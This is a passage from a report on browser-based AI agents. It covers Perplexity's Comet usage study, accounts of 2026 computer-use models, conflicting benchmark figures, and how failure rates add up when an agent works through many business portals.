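Usage records from a browser agent give a broader picture than case reports because they include people who had no results to announce. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) studied Comet, the Perplexity browser at the centre of Amazon's lawsuit. Most of the team worked for Perplexity. They had data on millions of users between July and October 2025, and used automated classifiers to sort the requests of 100,000 people who had used the agent.

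About 55% of requests were personal, 30% professional and 16% educational. The most common task was help with course exercises, at 9%. Research, editing documents and searching for products also ranked near the top. The classification's 90 tasks do not include requesting freight quotes or searching for tenders. People in supply chain and transport jobs made 2.0% of the requests, and people in construction made 1.6%. Shopping accounted for 19% of supply chain workers' requests, compared with 10% overall, though this may include some buying for work.

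Google's document tools, email, LinkedIn, YouTube and Amazon accounted for 43% of requests, and 16 sites or groups of sites accounted for 64%. The rest went to sites that each had 1% of requests or less. The five most popular sites received 96% of requests about professional networking but only 35% of those about shopping for services, the category closest to asking for a quote. A company that develops an agent gets far more practice on LinkedIn than on any regional haulier's form, and its users' overall satisfaction would mostly reflect the popular sites.

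The data have some large gaps for this purpose. Yang and colleagues excluded business accounts, so a freight broker with a company subscription wouldn't appear. Early users of Comet were probably keener on technology than most people. Some requests went through connectors to email and calendar programs, with no clicking involved. The study also counts requests whether or not the agent completed them, and it covers an agent that Perplexity has since replaced. The 2% shows that few individuals were using this agent for freight work in 2025, but not whether browser agents suit that work.

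### Accounts of the 2026 models

The newest models have impressed people who were disappointed by earlier ones. Furze (2026), an author and consultant who has followed these products since 2024, argues in *Computer Using AI is Solved* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra have "for the most part" solved computer use. He regularly uses Claude in his Chrome browser to manage parts of his website, update course materials and do business admin. He is less impressed by the products' adoption. Microsoft has put a similar feature in its Edge browser, but he has yet to meet anybody who knows it exists.

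Kim, who writes a technology newsletter, found a computer-use agent too slow and clumsy in 2025. After a weekend with Astra, Kim (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and the Fourth Exponential* that it easily handled basic financial spreadsheet tasks. ChatPRD, which publishes a show about working with AI and had early access, describes Astra operating a complicated customer-records workflow in the browser. OpenAI makes broader claims. Kim quotes its co-founder Greg Brockman as telling reporters that Astra can do anything a person can do with a computer, without an API, and OpenAI also advertises on its sales page that Astra can work across websites and internal tools that lack one.

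Two months before Astra, Steelman Labs, a start-up working on its own approach, reached the opposite conclusion in *Computer use is far from solved* (2026). It called agents "unreliable, slow and expensive" and argued that doing the work yourself was still easier. It cited the 20.6% full-completion score on OSWorld 2.0 and a best score of 26.2% on another test, Agents' Last Exam. It also argued that agents mostly work around the interface, and that larger models alone won't fix this.

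Part of the disagreement comes from timing. Full-completion scores on OSWorld 2.0 have roughly doubled since June, so the start-up's figure no longer describes the best agents. Scores on the other test, Agents' Last Exam, are harder to compare. OpenAI reported 59.3% for Astra in September, but its table also lists Claude Fable 5, which was already out by June, at 48.7%. The two sources therefore probably score the test differently, and the rise from 26.2% to 59.3% doesn't measure progress.

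The larger part is about what "solved" means. Furze works on sites he runs or knows well, in his own browser, and would soon notice if a page of his course looked wrong. He can also choose which jobs to hand over. Under those conditions, an agent that fails one time in ten is a great help. The building firm could be using the same model, but it sends its agent to 30 portals before anybody arrives at work, and at that failure rate it would get a complete list on about one morning in 25. Astra may well have cut the failure rate on ordinary forms from one in ten to one in fifty, but a weekend's trial couldn't show the difference, because an agent that fails one time in ten still gets through five tasks without a mistake 59% of the time.
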